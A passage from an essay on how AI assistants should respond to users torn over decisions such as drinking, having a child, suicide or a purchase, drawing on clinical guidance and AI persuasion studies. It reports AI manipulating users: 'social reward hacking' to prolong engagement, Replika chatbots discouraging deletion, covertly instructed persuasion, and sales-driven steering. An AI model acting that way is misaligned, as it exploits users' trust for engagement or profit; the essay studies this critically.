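These are good arguments for keeping mixed feelings but weaker ones for putting off a decision. Aoife can't live in both places, even if she loves both lives. Ventham and Coninx accept that committing fully to one option can relieve stress and end a tiring deliberation. An assistant can help users reach a decision without trying to remove their feelings for the other option. If someone has decided against having children and writes sadly about a friend's new baby, the assistant needn't reopen the question.

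### What clinicians do when a patient is torn

Clinicians often can't wait for a patient's mixed feelings to settle. *Two Minds, One Patient* (Moore, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) is a guide for them that distinguishes nine states of mind that can all look like ambivalence. The table applies its categories to invented people asking about having a child.

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Uninformedness | Doesn't know what fertility treatment involves |
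| Evolution | Has wanted a child slightly more each year |
| Indecisiveness | Hasn't worked out whether family or freedom matters more |
| Vacillation | Says yes one week and no the next |
| Vacillation to avoid conflict | Says yes to a mother and no to a partner |
| Contrarian vacillation | Disagrees with whoever is asking |
| Apathy | Hasn't really thought about it and doesn't want to |
| Indifference | Has thought about it and would be equally happy either way |
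| True ambivalence | Has thought it through and deeply wants both lives |

These people need different kinds of help. In his commentary *Ambivalence in Clinical Decision-Making*, the palliative care physician Joshua Briscoe notes that more information may only annoy or confuse someone whose views are still evolving, and that a deadline might help them more. An apathetic patient may respond to a firm recommendation, if only with an objection that reveals what they care about. An assistant can't tell from a single message whether someone's views are evolving or vacillating, because both take weeks to show. But it can ask how long the person has felt this way and whether their answer depends on who is asking.

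Bryanna Moore and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who helped write the article, discuss its advice in the GeriPal podcast episode *Ambivalence in Decision-Making*. Moore begins with open questions, tells patients that their struggle makes sense and asks what would help them feel confident. They may need a missing fact, more time or a sister's company. Clinicians can also suggest a time-limited trial, in which the patient tries one option for an agreed period and then reconsiders.

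Blumenthal-Barby warns against seizing on a hint of a decision just to end the uncertainty. An MI counsellor deliberately picks up on similar hints. When the parent said, "I suppose I could ask him to keep the wine for Friday," the counsellor immediately asked how. This helped because the parent had already chosen the goal. If the undecided person said, "I suppose we could start trying in spring," asking how could turn a passing thought into a plan.

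Moore and colleagues allow clinicians to recommend an option, or present it as the default, when a patient is truly ambivalent. Blumenthal-Barby recalls a patient in intensive care who went back and forth for months, which was very hard on the patient, the family and the staff. This ended when the physicians gathered at the bedside and offered hospice care as the default. She doubted that the patient had made an autonomous choice, but thought nothing else would have ended the impasse. Briscoe likewise argues that clinicians who leave patients alone with a hard decision may weaken the patients' ability to make it. But he adds that people sometimes choose against their own values just to escape the discomfort of ambivalence.

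This supports resolving some people's ambivalence. But the physicians had known their patient for months, the illness was forcing a decision, and other people were there to object. Those conditions rarely hold for someone typing to an assistant late at night.

### Applying the clinical rules to an assistant

The rules for counsellors suggest asking who set the target, whether the company gains, whether the user knows they are being steered and whether they can leave.

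A user who asks for help cutting down has set the goal and may drop it at any time. Someone who opens an insurer's wellness app may have agreed to discuss their health without agreeing that they should lose weight. An assistant can name the possible goal and ask whether the user wants help with it, and it should accept a refusal.

A company's gain from influencing users is harder to judge than a counsellor's, because the company can gain without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI that uses social cues to change what users want, in ways that lead to longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of their wellbeing. They consider it most worrying when nobody intended it. A developer's good intentions therefore don't rule it out, and outsiders need to know what the training rewarded and how the company makes money. A company that earns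 more from longer use benefits when an undecided person stays undecided and keeps coming back.

Users should also know which side the assistant favours and how it promotes that side. An app could display this throughout the conversation. But disclosure may not weaken the assistant's influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. A label that stated the assistant's aim might have a different effect. Even if it didn't, users would at least know that aim.

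Users can normally leave a chat more easily than a clinic session, because they can just close it. This changes if an employer or a court requires the app. If the company also profits from the outcome, it has both a stake and coercive power, and Miller and Rollnick rule out evocation entirely when both are present. Emotional attachment can also make it hard to leave. Kirk and colleagues report that some Replika companion chatbots have discouraged users from deleting the app.

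### How far an assistant can move people

These conditions matter more if assistants are good at changing minds. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had averaged about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

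AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, while one with the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

The AI seems to have succeeded by saying more, which is nearly the opposite of MI. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the speed and length of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders described their own methods, and the subject was policy, so this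 doesn't test evocation on a personal decision. But the findings suggest that an assistant could steer people effectively without using MI.

Most of the effect had faded among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. This fading makes persuasion less worrying when people can reverse what they did, but it is less reassuring if they have had a child or left a partner in the meantime.

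Steering was much weaker in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general assistant. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.07), while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. In terms of support for a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

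One reason is that the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. But this explains only part of the difference. If the instruction had no effect on those people, the average effect on the rest would be 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06, which is only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The assistant usually made its case in passing, and brief remarks seem to persuade less than a whole conversation.

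Someone who is torn about a child or a partner brings up the subject themselves, often repeatedly. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had told either to present social media favourably or to weigh its pros and cons evenly. People who had the favourable version were 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media afterwards, and a difference of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. By the conversion used for the MI trials, the initial difference means that a randomly chosen person from the favourable group would have about a 55% chance of being more positive than one from the balanced group.

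That effect is small for one person, but an assistant can have it on very many people. Suppose a million undecided people consult the same assistant about having a child. If its lean changed one decision in a hundred, it would change 10,000 decisions. A counsellor who saw 40 such clients a year and changed one decision in five would change eight a year. Counsellors also lean in different directions, so some of their influence cancels out.

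### Four users

The table compares the three responses for four users. The first has asked for help drinking less, and the last is talking to an assistant run by the seller.

| User is torn about | Resolve | Mirror | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | Acceptable if open: support the user's own plan | Gives a different answer at night and in the morning | Useful for planning for bad days |
| Having a child | Hard to justify | Shows understanding, but may prolong the indecision | The best default |
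| Suicide | Side openly with staying alive | Acknowledge the pain without endorsing death | Help with the next few hours, without a list of pros and cons |
| A purchase | Never towards buying | Must include the doubts | Facts, full cost and return terms |

In the parent's case, an assistant can take a side because the parent chose it, but it should also ask about the bad days, which the MI counsellor skipped. Two weeks without wine on weeknights would be a good time-limited trial. Someone who drinks heavily every day should get medical advice before trying this, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

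Nobody can try parenthood for a limited time, although looking after a niece for a week may help a little. Someone undecided about having children also has no agreed goal that an assistant could hold them to. It may still be right to press them about when to decide. If they say that three years of indecision is making them miserable, the assistant can suggest setting a date for the decision. It would be taking a side against further delay, which the person has asked to end, without favouring either choice about children.

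When a user is considering suicide, an assistant should side with staying alive. Ventham and Coninx argue convincingly that ambivalence doesn't show the user is irrational, and that any intervention needs another justification. One is that death can't be undone. Siding with staying alive also fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing a regrettable outcome takes less certainty than bringing about a particular one.

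Ventham and Coninx also report that patients are less likely to die by suicide when their wish to live is at least as strong as their wish to die. The assistant therefore doesn't have to make anyone wholehearted about living. If someone who had seemed certain about wanting to die becomes unsure, that is already progress and gives other people time to help.

Listing reasons on both sides would be dangerous when someone is ambivalent about suicide. People who wrongly see themselves as a burden may count their family's interests as a reason to die. The assistant should listen to what is causing the pain, ask whether the person is in immediate danger and help them reach a crisis service or someone nearby. It can also encourage them to keep away from anything they might use to harm themselves.

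The last user is on a retailer's website, torn about buying a £1,500 exercise bike. They want to get fit, but they now hang clothes on the last exercise machine they bought. A coach with nothing to gain from the sale could fairly ask, "How would you feel after a month of morning rides?" If the retailer's assistant asks the same question, it is using MI to sell, which the founders of the method forbid. The user would also find the question harder to recognise as a sales pitch than an ordinary one.

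The retailer's stake doesn't prevent its assistant from mentioning the clothes rail or suggesting a cheaper way to start. To check for bias, developers could run the same conversation twice, once with a bike that earns the company money and once with one that doesn't. If the assistant asks about morning rides only in the first conversation, it is trying to sell the bike.
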